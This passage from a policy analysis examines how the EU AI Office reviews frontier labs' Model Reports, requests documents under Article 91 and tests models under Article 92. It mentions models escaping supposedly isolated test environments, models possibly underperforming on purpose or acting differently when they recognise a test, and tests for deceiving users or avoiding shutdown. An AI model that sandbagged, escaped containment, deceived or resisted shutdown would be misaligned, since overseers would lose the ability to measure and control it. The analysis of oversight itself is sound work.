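- a standard procedure and a reporting template for assessing risk with these tests;
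- red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave), uplift studies and other complex tests, when the Office asks for them;
- regular briefings on new models, incidents, safeguards and testing techniques.

The risk models may be the most useful of these to reviewers. Without its own model, the Office can only ask whether a figure such as the 10% of criminal groups in the invented cyber example looks reasonable. If its contractor's model gives 20%, staff can ask the provider to explain the difference. Both estimates might still contain the same error, particularly if they rely on the same few studies and experts.

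If a provider trains a model on a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, the model's score overstates what it can do on unfamiliar tasks. Private tests avoid this problem because the provider has never seen the tasks, but the Office has to keep them secret and replace any that leak.

The contract for testing agents covers software, cloud infrastructure and methods for running complex tests in which a model takes actions. It supports work on all the risks, since an agent could attack a network, manipulate people or evade control.

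In February 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, announced that it would lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for three years (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Its partners are SaferAI, which developed the quantitative cyber models described earlier, and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming under the contract on harmful manipulation. SecureBio already had a contract for biological threat evaluations with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026), so some of the Office's advisers also know how another government tests for biological threats.

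The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the contract for sociotechnical risks, which runs to the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford, according to Technopolis's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). Technopolis had earlier helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice.

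These are modest sums. The €1.8 million FAR.AI contract comes to €600,000 a year, shared among six organisations. That would pay for five specialists if each costs €120,000 a year with overheads. They might build a good set of tests and risk models, but a single large uplift study could take up much of their year.

Few organisations are qualified to evaluate systemic risks, and providers also need independent external evaluators for them, so the same organisation could design the Office's tests and sell its services to the companies that will have to take them. SaferAI, for example, helped write G42's safety framework. If G42 submitted a Model Report, the Office would have good reason to exclude SaferAI from the review.

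The tender notice does not list reading Model Reports among the contractors' shared tasks. Contractors can give the Office better tools for the review, but its own staff have to decide whether a provider's argument is sound.

### Help from other EU bodies

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, including the department's cybersecurity unit. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández. ENISA also has a permanent seat on the Advisory Forum, a separate body in which companies, academics and civil society groups advise on the Act. Its knowledge of real attacks could help provide information that model tests cannot, such as how many criminal groups there are and what methods they use.

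The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, runs the Panel's secretariat with the Office, so the Centre's staff can help with conflicts of interest and the Panel's working procedures as well as with science.

The Office has also tested models with foreign governments. It was one of three members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that ran the cybersecurity tests for agents in a joint exercise in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). At least some of its staff can therefore run such tests, although an exercise among partners is easier than testing a model against its provider's wishes.

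### A rough estimate of the workload

Whether 40 people are enough depends on how many reports the Office receives and how closely it reads them. The estimate below covers only reading documents. The range of 5 to 15 providers comes from the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, and every other input is an illustrative assumption.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
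| Providers | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| New models per provider per year that need a full review | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Staff days per new Model Report | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Report updates per provider per year | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Staff days per update | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Staff days per year on each provider's Framework | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total staff days per year** | **375** | **2,200** | **9,600** |
| **Full-time staff, at 200 days a year each** | **2** | **11** | **48** |

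The 60 days in the middle case consist of ten for each of the Code's four named risks and 20 for safeguards, security, legal questions and writing up. The safety unit would have the equivalent of 20 full-time reviewers, or 4,000 days a year, if it could spend half its time on reviews and the rest on running tests, managing contractors, answering providers' questions and handling incidents. Those 4,000 days would be enough for the middle case but less than half of what the high case requires.

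The results differ by a factor of 25, so the estimate can't show that the Office has enough staff. The days per report are especially uncertain. In the middle case, raising that input alone from 30 to 100 days increases the result from 6.5 to 17 people. The Office could replace this guess with a real figure by recording how long its reviews take.

Yearly averages also hide timing problems. Together, twenty reviewers have about 333 working days a month, and five new reports in the same month would take up 300 of them. Finishing one 60-day review within 15 business days of a model's release would take four people working full-time.

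Specialists are also not interchangeable, so a unit with many cybersecurity specialists could have spare capacity overall and still fall behind on biology. In the middle case, 30 new reports a year need 300 days of work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If the Office had two experts in this field who spent half their time on reports, they could supply only 200 days.

The number of reports could also rise sharply if hundreds of models pass the Act's computing threshold. Even if most were similarly safe to an earlier model and needed only a short check, 200 checks of five days each would take five people a year.

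### The dispute over capacity

Voss argued around the end of 2024 that the Office needed more than 200 people to implement the AI Act's rules. That figure covers much more than Model Reports, so it can't be checked against the estimate above. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, told Transformer in 2025 that the Office needed more staff to meet its legal deadlines. The institute donates to Transformer's publisher.

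In November 2026, three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify them, for example those about computing power use and test results.

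The weakness described in the letter is real. A careful reader of a Model Report can find a missing scenario or a faulty calculation, but cannot tell whether the provider left out its worst test results. External evaluators only partly solve this problem, because the provider chooses them.

Verifying providers' test results would take much more work than reading them. If one person spent the Code's 20 business days repeating tests for each of the four named risks, each model would take 80 extra days and 30 models would take 2,400. The total in the middle case would rise to 4,600 days, more than the 4,000 available. The Office could instead repeat only the tests on which a provider's case depends, or a random selection. If providers did not know which results the Office would check, they would have a reason to report all of them accurately.

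Before the letter appeared, Virkkunen had emphasised in her answer to Parliament that from August 2026 providers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models. In July the Commission also planned a call to increase Europe's capacity to evaluate models by 2027, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reported in September that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wanted to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluation and verification. She and Virkkunen thus accept much of the letter's aim, but the AI Office can make little use of legal access to models without people who can test them.

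Transformer reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, and that it started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. These sums are not annual budgets for the same period, so they allow only a rough comparison of resources. The institute tests models and studies their risks but does not enforce any law, while the Office must also handle legal procedures and supervise companies.

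Before the leaders' meeting on AI in November, Finland and Estonia called for Europe to be able to evaluate the most advanced models independently. In October, Hungary had proposed a team of independent evaluators with security clearance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, a Romanian report based on documents seen by Politico. Such a team could be especially useful for biological and nuclear risks, where a realistic test may itself contain dangerous information.

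## Requesting documents from a provider

A reviewer who finds a gap in a Model Report, such as an attack rate with no source, has to get the missing information from the provider. The AI Office can ask for it informally. If the provider doesn't supply it, the Commission can send a formal request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act.

### From conversation to formal request

The Office prefers to start by talking with the provider. The European Commission's FAQ entry *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogues are not enough. These dialogues are quick and let engineers explain a calculation to other engineers, but a provider can decline to answer.

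Article 91 also allows the Office to hold a "structured dialogue" before it sends a request (European Commission, *Article 91*). This step is optional, and the provider cannot insist on it. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a European Commission regulation on testing models and on proceedings that may end in a fine, gives the Commission five years from an infringement to impose a fine. An invitation to a structured dialogue or a request for information restarts that period, which ends after ten years at the latest, not counting time spent in court.

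The Commission can send a request without suspecting an infringement and before opening proceedings. It can ask for any documentation the provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". For a signatory, this could include test logs, internal emails or the spreadsheet behind a risk estimate.

It is less clear whether a provider must produce something new. In the invented cyber example, the provider could take a few minutes to recalculate its expected losses on the assumption that 20% of criminal groups attempt an attack instead of 10%. The Office could reasonably treat the result as information. A new uplift study would take months, and a provider would have a good argument that Article 91 does not require one.

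According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Scientific Panel can ask for documents through a rapporteur, or it can prompt a request by issuing a formal alert, which needs a simple majority of its members.

### What a request contains and who answers it

The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It must also set a deadline, but Article 91 does not specify how long this should be. A provider can ask for an extension before the deadline expires, giving reasons, and the Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm its investigation.

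The provider or its representative must supply the information. Lawyers may answer on a provider's behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for any errors.

Providers normally send their answers electronically. An answer counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it. A file that contains malware does not count, but the provider gets a chance to correct the problem. This rule could make it difficult to submit evidence about cyber risks, because the log of a hacking test may contain working attack code. The Office would have to agree on a safe way to transfer it. The Commission can also arrange for a provider to share information in real time through a software interface, which would suit a running count of blocked requests.

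A provider that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine. A law firm's article on the legal commentary site Mondaq puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives €7.5 million or 1%. Those figures appear in Article 99(5), which covers incorrect information about AI systems, so Christoph probably took them from the wrong provision.

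### Why "simple" requests still bind model providers

The Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. The requests' title is confusing because the Omnibus uses the same term for requests that a company is free to ignore.

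That rule is in Article 75a of the AI Act, which was added by the Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rule covers the AI systems that the Office supervises, such as chatbots built on a company's own model. The Office can ask about these systems by simple request or by decision. In a simple request, the Office must tell the company that answering is voluntary but that any answer must be correct and not misleading. Mondaq's article describes this rule accurately and treats requests about models separately.

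Article 91 provides for only one kind of request to model providers, who "shall supply the information requested". The implementing regulation does not add a voluntary kind. Virkkunen's answer to Parliament, as reported by Pisonero Hernández, also described requests as mandatory. A model provider that does not answer a request can therefore be in breach of the Act, even if the letter calls the request "simple".

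The title could still cause confusion when one company provides both a model and a system. A question about GPT-4 falls under Article 91, while a question about ChatGPT may fall under Article 75a. The legal basis stated in the letter determines whether the company must answer. If the Commission asked both kinds of question without saying which were voluntary, the company would have a reasonable defence against a fine. The Office could avoid this by dropping the word "simple" from its letters about models.

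### No inspections of premises for models

The Office has stronger investigative powers over AI systems than over models:

| Power | General-purpose AI models | AI systems the Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Binding requests for information | Yes, under Article 91 | Yes, if made by decision |
| Inspections of business premises | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Questioning staff during an inspection | No | Yes |
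| Ordering a company to keep documents | No express power | Yes |

For models, recital 164 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lists requests for information, evaluations and requests for measures. The list follows the word "including", so it is not strictly complete. But officials normally need an explicit legal basis to enter a company's premises, and the Omnibus provides one only for AI systems.

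The power would be of limited use for models anyway, because most of the leading developers work mainly outside the EU. The greater disadvantage is that the Office cannot search for documents a provider has left out or ask the people who built the risk model unexpected questions. Article 91 also applies only to the provider, so the Commission cannot use it to compel external evaluators, cloud companies or former employees to provide information, though they can volunteer it.

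An inspection of a company's chatbot might turn up documents about the underlying model. Article 75a lets the Office use what it finds for the purposes of the AI Act, which presumably include enforcing the rules on models. But the Office must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, so it could not openly use a chatbot inspection to search for the model's risk assessment.

### Confidentiality

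The duty of confidentiality in Article 78 also covers a provider's answers to requests, so the provider cannot refuse a request on the ground that the information is a trade secret.

In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to identify the confidential passages in each document and supply a version without them. If the provider fails to do so, the Commission may assume the document contains nothing confidential. The Commission can also disclose information that a provider considers secret if it disagrees that the information is secret or if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The provider then has a week to object, and the Commission can overrule the objection in a reasoned decision.

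One provider's documents can also become evidence against another. Suppose the Commission uses company A's risk model to show that company B's methods are not state of the art. B's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could normally read A's document in full, while B's own staff would see only a version without A's secrets. These advisers must not be B's employees, and they must tell the Commission if they join B or one of its competitors during the investigation or within three years of its end.

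In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers if disclosure would harm A more than it would help B's defence. This test does not mention harm to the public. If the document were a risk model describing how to make a biological weapon, the danger to the public would matter far more than any commercial harm to A.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, about three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq's article to 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August. Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, which may explain Mondaq's date.

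The Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). In October, Virkkunen said about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests alone, but judging by Virkkunen's figures, 30 is probably closer to the total number of companies contacted.

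The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal dialogues. By 7 August, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had found 39 such summaries and thought 20 models still lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

The safety requests covered three topics. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euractiv, describes them in the most detail:

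- *Security.* The Commission asked how providers protect their models and physical infrastructure, and how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model.
- *External evaluation.* It asked what access outside evaluators get and what the provider does with their safety recommendations.
- *Monitoring.* It asked how providers keep track of the use of their models after release.

According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. TVN24 reports that the Commission also sent the companies guidance on how external evaluation should work. A provider that later falls short of this guidance will find it hard to claim it did not know what the Office expected.

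The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Nemko Digital reports that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

Before the powers took effect, Christoph had suggested that the Office send requests to every signatory so that requests would become routine. The Office sent fewer than that, but its roughly ten safety requests are still a large number if only 5 to 15 providers have models with systemic risk, as the Code's drafters expected. The requests therefore look more like general supervision than a response to one company's failure, although they followed several hacking incidents involving AI models that summer.

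### What the answers can reveal about a risk model

None of the published descriptions mentions risk models, scenarios or probability estimates. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55, and some of these may have covered risk assessment. Even if none did, the answers on the three safety topics could help a reviewer check a risk model.

Answers on security help show how far the provider can rely on its safeguards. In the invented example, safeguards that block 80% of attackers reduce expected losses from €48 million to about €26 million a year. Criminals who steal the model's weights can run it without those safeguards. If there is a 25% chance that criminals steal the weights and all the groups get a copy, expected losses rise to about €31 million a year (0.75 × 25.6 + 0.25 × 48). A provider that reports €26 million has assumed that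 nobody will steal the model. Answers about isolated test environments could show whether the provider has considered attacks the model starts by itself.

Information on external evaluators helps the reviewer interpret the 12% success rate. If the evaluators had only a week, or could test the model only with all its safeguards in place, they may have underestimated what it can do. Their recommendations can also show the reviewer which scenarios may be missing, for example if they advised the provider to test attacks on hospitals and the provider did not.

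A provider whose monitoring has led it to suspend accounts linked to 30 different groups in a year cannot easily defend an estimate of 20 attempts. But a provider that finds no misuse may have poor monitoring, so the Office also needs to know how the provider looks for misuse.

The copyright requests are less relevant because a summary of training data contains little about how likely a harm is. But it might show that a provider used a large collection of hacking tutorials, which would be a reason to look more closely at its cyber tests.

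### Whistleblowers and complaints

The Office can also learn about gaps through its three channels for whistleblowers and complaints, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes.

The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This is probably the most valuable channel for risk models, because an employee may know that a manager removed a scenario from the report, or that the provider repeated a test until the model scored below a risk tier.

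An anonymous report is rarely enough to prove an infringement, but the Office can use it to decide what to request. It has to word the request carefully, because asking for one particular email could reveal who made the report. For example, a request for all drafts of the provider's cyber scenarios from the three months before the model's release would include the evidence without pointing to one person.

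Companies that build AI systems on another company's model can complain under Article 89(2) if they suspect its provider has broken the rules. They must identify themselves and give reasons, with evidence where possible. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing the proceedings without a decision on a fine. These companies rarely see a provider's risk model, but they know how the AI model behaves in real products. For example, one might discover the model's safeguards stop working when it can access a company's internal files. Some may hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on.

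Anyone can use the general complaint tool, but it covers only AI systems and excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55. A university researcher who finds a serious flaw in a provider's published risk assessment therefore has no formal complaint channel, but can still write to the Office or try to persuade members of the Scientific Panel to act.

### A well-aimed request about a risk model

The wording of a request affects how useful the answer is and whether the Commission can punish an omission. If the Office asks a provider to "describe how you estimated the frequency of attacks", the provider can reply with two general paragraphs that would be hard to prove incomplete. If it asks for every such estimate made before release, with the date, author and source of each, leaving one out is a clear breach.

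A request can also be too broad. "All documents on cyber risk" could produce tens of thousands of files, far more than a safety unit of about 40 people could read. For the invented example, the Office could ask for the following:

| Information to request | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The spreadsheet or code behind the €48 million estimate | Whether the calculation is correct and which inputs matter most |
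| All estimates of the share of groups that would attempt an attack | Whether the provider chose an unusually low figure |
| Scenarios the provider considered but left out, with reasons | Whether it ignored an obvious kind of attack |
| An index of all test runs, including abandoned ones | Whether it left out unfavourable results |
| Earlier drafts of the risk tiers, with the test results available at the time | Whether it moved a tier after seeing the model's score |
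| External evaluators' recommendations and the provider's replies | Which assumptions outsiders disputed |

Suppose the second item shows that five analysts estimated the share of groups at 10%, 15%, 20%, 20% and 30%, and the provider used the lowest figure. The average is 19%, which would mean 38 attempts a year and expected losses of about €91 million. This is nearly twice the reported figure and well above the €50 million that the provider's own safety margin allows. The provider may have had a good reason for using the lowest estimate, but it would have to explain that reason.

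The index of test runs lets the Office choose its own sample. It could pick 100 runs at random and request their full records in a second letter, so the provider could not select the most favourable ones.

The Office can also ask several providers the same question. The number of criminal groups and how often they attack without AI do not depend on which provider's model is under review. If one provider assumes 20 attempts a year and another assumes 100 for the same kind of attack, at least one is wrong or they are counting different things. The Office can ask both to justify their figures without telling either what the other assumed.

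## Testing the model when documents are not enough

Even a complete set of documents describes tests that the provider designed and ran. Somebody else has to test the model to find out whether it performs as the provider reports. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

### Two grounds for an evaluation

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model for either of two purposes:

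- *To assess compliance.* The Office may test any general-purpose model if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to judge whether the provider meets its duties.
- *To investigate systemic risks at Union level.* This applies only to models with systemic risk, "in particular" after a formal warning from the Scientific Panel.

The Office therefore has to try to get the answer from documents before it evaluates a model to assess compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such an evaluation as an escalation. The Act doesn't define "insufficient", but the word can reasonably cover full and honest answers that leave the question open. In the invented cyber example, the provider could hand over every record of its uplift study, and the Office would still have results from only 20 testers in each group, too few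 for a precise estimate.

The Commission can test a model to investigate systemic risks without having made an earlier request or suspecting an infringement, even if the provider has fully followed the Code.

In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, but the Board has no veto. Before requesting access, the Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. That would be sensible, because evaluators who know which tests the provider has run can spend their time on what remains untested.

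### The access the Commission can demand

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission demands access by a formal decision, which must specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the request must also state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the fines for failing to provide access.

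The decision can set minimum requirements for the model's speed and for how many requests it can handle. These requirements can affect how long testing takes. For example, running 500 intrusion tasks 100 times each requires 50,000 runs, which would take 50 days if the provider allows 1,000 runs a day and five days if it allows 10,000.

The regulation lists several kinds of access. The right-hand column below illustrates what each could add to a review of a cyber risk model.

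| Access | What evaluators could test with it |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | What the model does for an ordinary customer, with safeguards in place |
| Internal access | What a version without the usual refusals can do |
| Model weights | What criminals could do if they stole the model and trained it further |
| Source code | Whether a filter works as the Model Report describes |
| Hosting infrastructure | Whether the model could break out of its environment |
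| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | Which safeguard stopped an attack, and what happens without it |

The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not easily justify demanding a model's weights to measure how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests. Within that limit, it can ask for everything the provider's employees can use, and more. The provider must also remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

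The Commission may require the provider to turn off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as this is needed to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality. With logging on, a provider could see which attacks the evaluators were trying and block them before the test ended. It could also learn the contents of the Office's private tests and train later models on them. But some safeguards depend on logs, such as suspending accounts after several suspicious requests, and a test with logging off would make the provider's protection look weaker than it is. Evaluators would need to test such safeguards separately, for instance through ordinary customer accounts that the provider cannot identify as theirs.

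The Commission's power to demand access to a model before release is less clear, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model does not cover models used only for research and development. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. On that view, a compulsory evaluation would normally begin after customers had started using the model. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing the evaluation.

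### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. To find experts, it can publish a call for expressions of interest and keep a standing list of suitable people, from which it can later choose without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or hire experts through a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules.

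When the European Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also look at the expert's contracts with the provider under review, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. A contract with a competitor matters because the expert may see trade secrets that the competitor would like to have.

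The Commission must weigh these factors, but none of them automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban on recent contracts would exclude many people who know how to test advanced models, since AI companies are among the main customers for such tests. The Commission must also consider whether the expert has evaluated models for it before. The regulation doesn't explain why, but an evaluator who depends on repeat work from the Commission might be reluctant to report that a suspected problem does not exist.

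Each expert must declare their interests, remain independent throughout the appointment and keep the provider's information confidential. The Commission must assess an expert's information security before appointing them, which is particularly important if they will have access to the model's weights.

The Office is separately developing a system to score the qualifications and independence of the evaluators that providers hire, as described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office could sensibly hold its own experts to at least the same standard.

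### What a provider can contest

A provider may send the Commission reasoned observations if it believes an expert lacks the required expertise, independence or objectivity. The Commission may end the appointment on the basis of these observations only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also end an appointment if a material change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence. This second standard is lower, so a provider that discovers the expert has just signed a contract with a competitor would do better to rely on it.

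Because of a drafting error, the provision on observations refers to Article 3(4), which concerns confidentiality, instead of Article 3(5), which contains the observations. The Dutch text of the European Commission's regulation has the same error. A court would probably read the provision as its context requires, but the Commission should correct the error before a provider's lawyers use it.

A provider can also ask for more time, as it can with a request for information. The regulation contains no special procedure for disputing the kind of access the Commission requests. A provider could still argue that the Commission has asked for more than the evaluation needs. Under general EU law, it can also challenge a binding decision in court, but a challenge does not normally suspend the decision.

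### Qualified alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel can urge the Office to act by issuing a *qualified alert* under Article 90. According to the Future of Life Institute, it may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must include a contact point for the provider, the relevant facts and the reasons for the Panel's suspicion.

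Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. Issuing it requires a simple majority of the whole Panel, currently 31 of 60 members, while a request for a provider's documents needs the support of 20. The threshold for an alert is demanding because most members have no access to confidential files and would have to rely on published research, public incidents and their colleagues' arguments.

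After an alert, the Commission can request information, evaluate the model, request corrective measures or designate the model as one with systemic risk. It can do most of this without an alert, so the deadline that an alert sets may matter more. Under the European Commission's rules for the Panel, the Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers. If it decides not to, it must close the alert. If it decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, and a rapporteur and two contributors from the Panel advise on the measures.

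The Commission may then appoint a Panel member to test the model. It must check whether this would affect the member's current work for the Panel and, if so, reassign that work. The rules don't expressly prevent a member who voted for the alert from doing the evaluation, but the provider could question that member's objectivity. Choosing another expert would avoid that dispute.

No qualified alert was publicly known by early December 2026. The European Commission's page on the Panel, updated on 5 November, mentions the special October meeting on loss of control but no alert. The list of documents that the Panel's secretariat must publish does not expressly include alerts, so the Panel could have issued one without the public knowing.

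### Voluntary access and the Commission's test environments

The Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026. In November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information, although investigations are also possible (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported in December that officials were still examining OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers. The implementing regulation does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so one could have begun without public notice.

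All known access to models so far has been voluntary. In May 2026, before the powers took effect, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had not yet decided whether the AI Office, ENISA or another part of its digital department would use it. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, but the talks were not far enough along for its spokesman to discuss possible access. At that time, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only public body known to have tested Mythos directly.

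ENISA later gained access to Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported on 10 September. The agency was already testing it by then, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Gouin-Peyrot's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that the EU wanted to improve its own security.

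A test designed to help defenders can also help the Office, for example by showing how quickly the model finds weaknesses in widely used software. But defenders use the results to decide what to repair, while the Office needs to check whether the provider's estimate of the risk is right. When access is voluntary, the company can also negotiate which version it provides and when. Three months is a long wait to check a Model Report that the provider had to send by the model's release.

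In September the Commission also said that it was building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. The German trade publication etailment, relaying a report by Heise, wrote that the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but would not give details. The Commission did not say which model versions it would test.

Such an environment has to stop the model from reaching outside systems as well as protect its weights from theft. During the summer's incidents, models reached real companies' systems from tests that were supposed to be isolated. If the Office's evaluators made a similar mistake, the Commission could cause the kind of harm it was investigating. Testing on the provider's servers would avoid moving the weights but leave the evaluators dependent on the provider's security and technical support.

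The Office is also considering much longer evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announced an online workshop in January 2027 on *embedded evaluations*, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Open questions include whether evaluators should see training data and incident records, how to resolve disputes over the scope of their work, and what they may publish.

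An evaluator who spent months at a provider could watch its staff choose tests and argue about the results, which someone testing through an API for a week cannot see. The workshop will not by itself give anyone a right to enter a company's offices, and the regulation's reference to employee-level access concerns access to the model, not to the offices.

### What a test can settle

A test can check what the model can do. Suppose the Commission repeats the uplift study from the invented example with 200 testers in each group, and 75% succeed with the model, compared with 60% in the provider's study. If 25% still succeed without it, the model triples the testers' success rate. If the provider's method for applying this result to real attacks is sound, 15% of attempts would succeed instead of 12%. Expected losses would be €60 million a year instead of €48 million, which is above the €50 million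 that the provider's safety margin allows.

Successes are stronger evidence than failures. If the model breaks into a realistic practice network, the evaluators know that it can. If it fails 100 times in a row, they are much less certain that it can't, because a model that succeeds in 3% of attempts has about a 5% chance of failing all 100 (0.97^100). The model might also have failed because the evaluators gave it poor tools or instructions, or because it deliberately performed below its ability.

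Evaluators can also test the strength of a safeguard. Suppose the Commission asks 20 skilled people to spend two weeks trying to get past the safeguards in the example, and 18 succeed. If real attackers do equally well, the safeguards stop only 10% of them instead of the 80% the provider claimed, and expected losses are nearly as high as they would be without safeguards.

Sometimes a test can almost settle the whole question. If the number of attempts stays the same, the losses that the model adds are

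attempts × increase in the success rate × cost of each success.

If good tests show that the model gives attackers no useful help at any step, the increase is close to zero, so it matters little whether there are 20 attempts a year or 200. But if the tests find a substantial increase, the result depends heavily on the other two numbers.

### What a test cannot settle

Testing the model cannot show how many attackers there are. In the example, if there are 400 criminal groups instead of 200 and the same share of them attack, expected losses are €96 million instead of €48 million, but the model's test score would be the same. The Office would have to look for the number of groups in police records, industry surveys and reports from victims.

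Evaluators also cannot learn from a test what attackers want. Suppose they find that a model can shut down a simulated power station. A criminal group that lives on ransom payments may have no interest in shutting down a real one, while a hostile state might do it during a war. The probability of an attack depends on these motives, and police forces and intelligence agencies probably know most about them.

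The severity of the harm also depends on circumstances outside the model. Evaluators might measure how many computers the model can disable on a practice network before somebody notices, but they could not tell from this whether a real victim would have working backups and reopen the next day, or lose a month's business.

For loss of control, testing can cover more of the risk model, because the danger comes from the AI model itself. Evaluators can give it a goal and see whether it deceives its users or tries to avoid being shut down. But they cannot be sure whether it would behave the same way if it did not recognise the test, or how much damage it would do if it escaped.

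Tests also depend on decisions about when to stop and what result would be conclusive. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access to a model does not reveal these choices and that providers do not have to disclose them as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy to make the choices visible without prescribing how companies should make them. The paper is right about access, but its second claim is too broad for signatories of the Code, who must explain how they decided to proceed and give the Office a record of their key decisions if it asks. In the example, an evaluator who finds a success rate of 75% can show that the provider's 60% was too low. The Office would still have to go back to the documents to find out whether the provider stopped testing because the score was about to reach its risk tier.

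## Ordering changes and imposing fines

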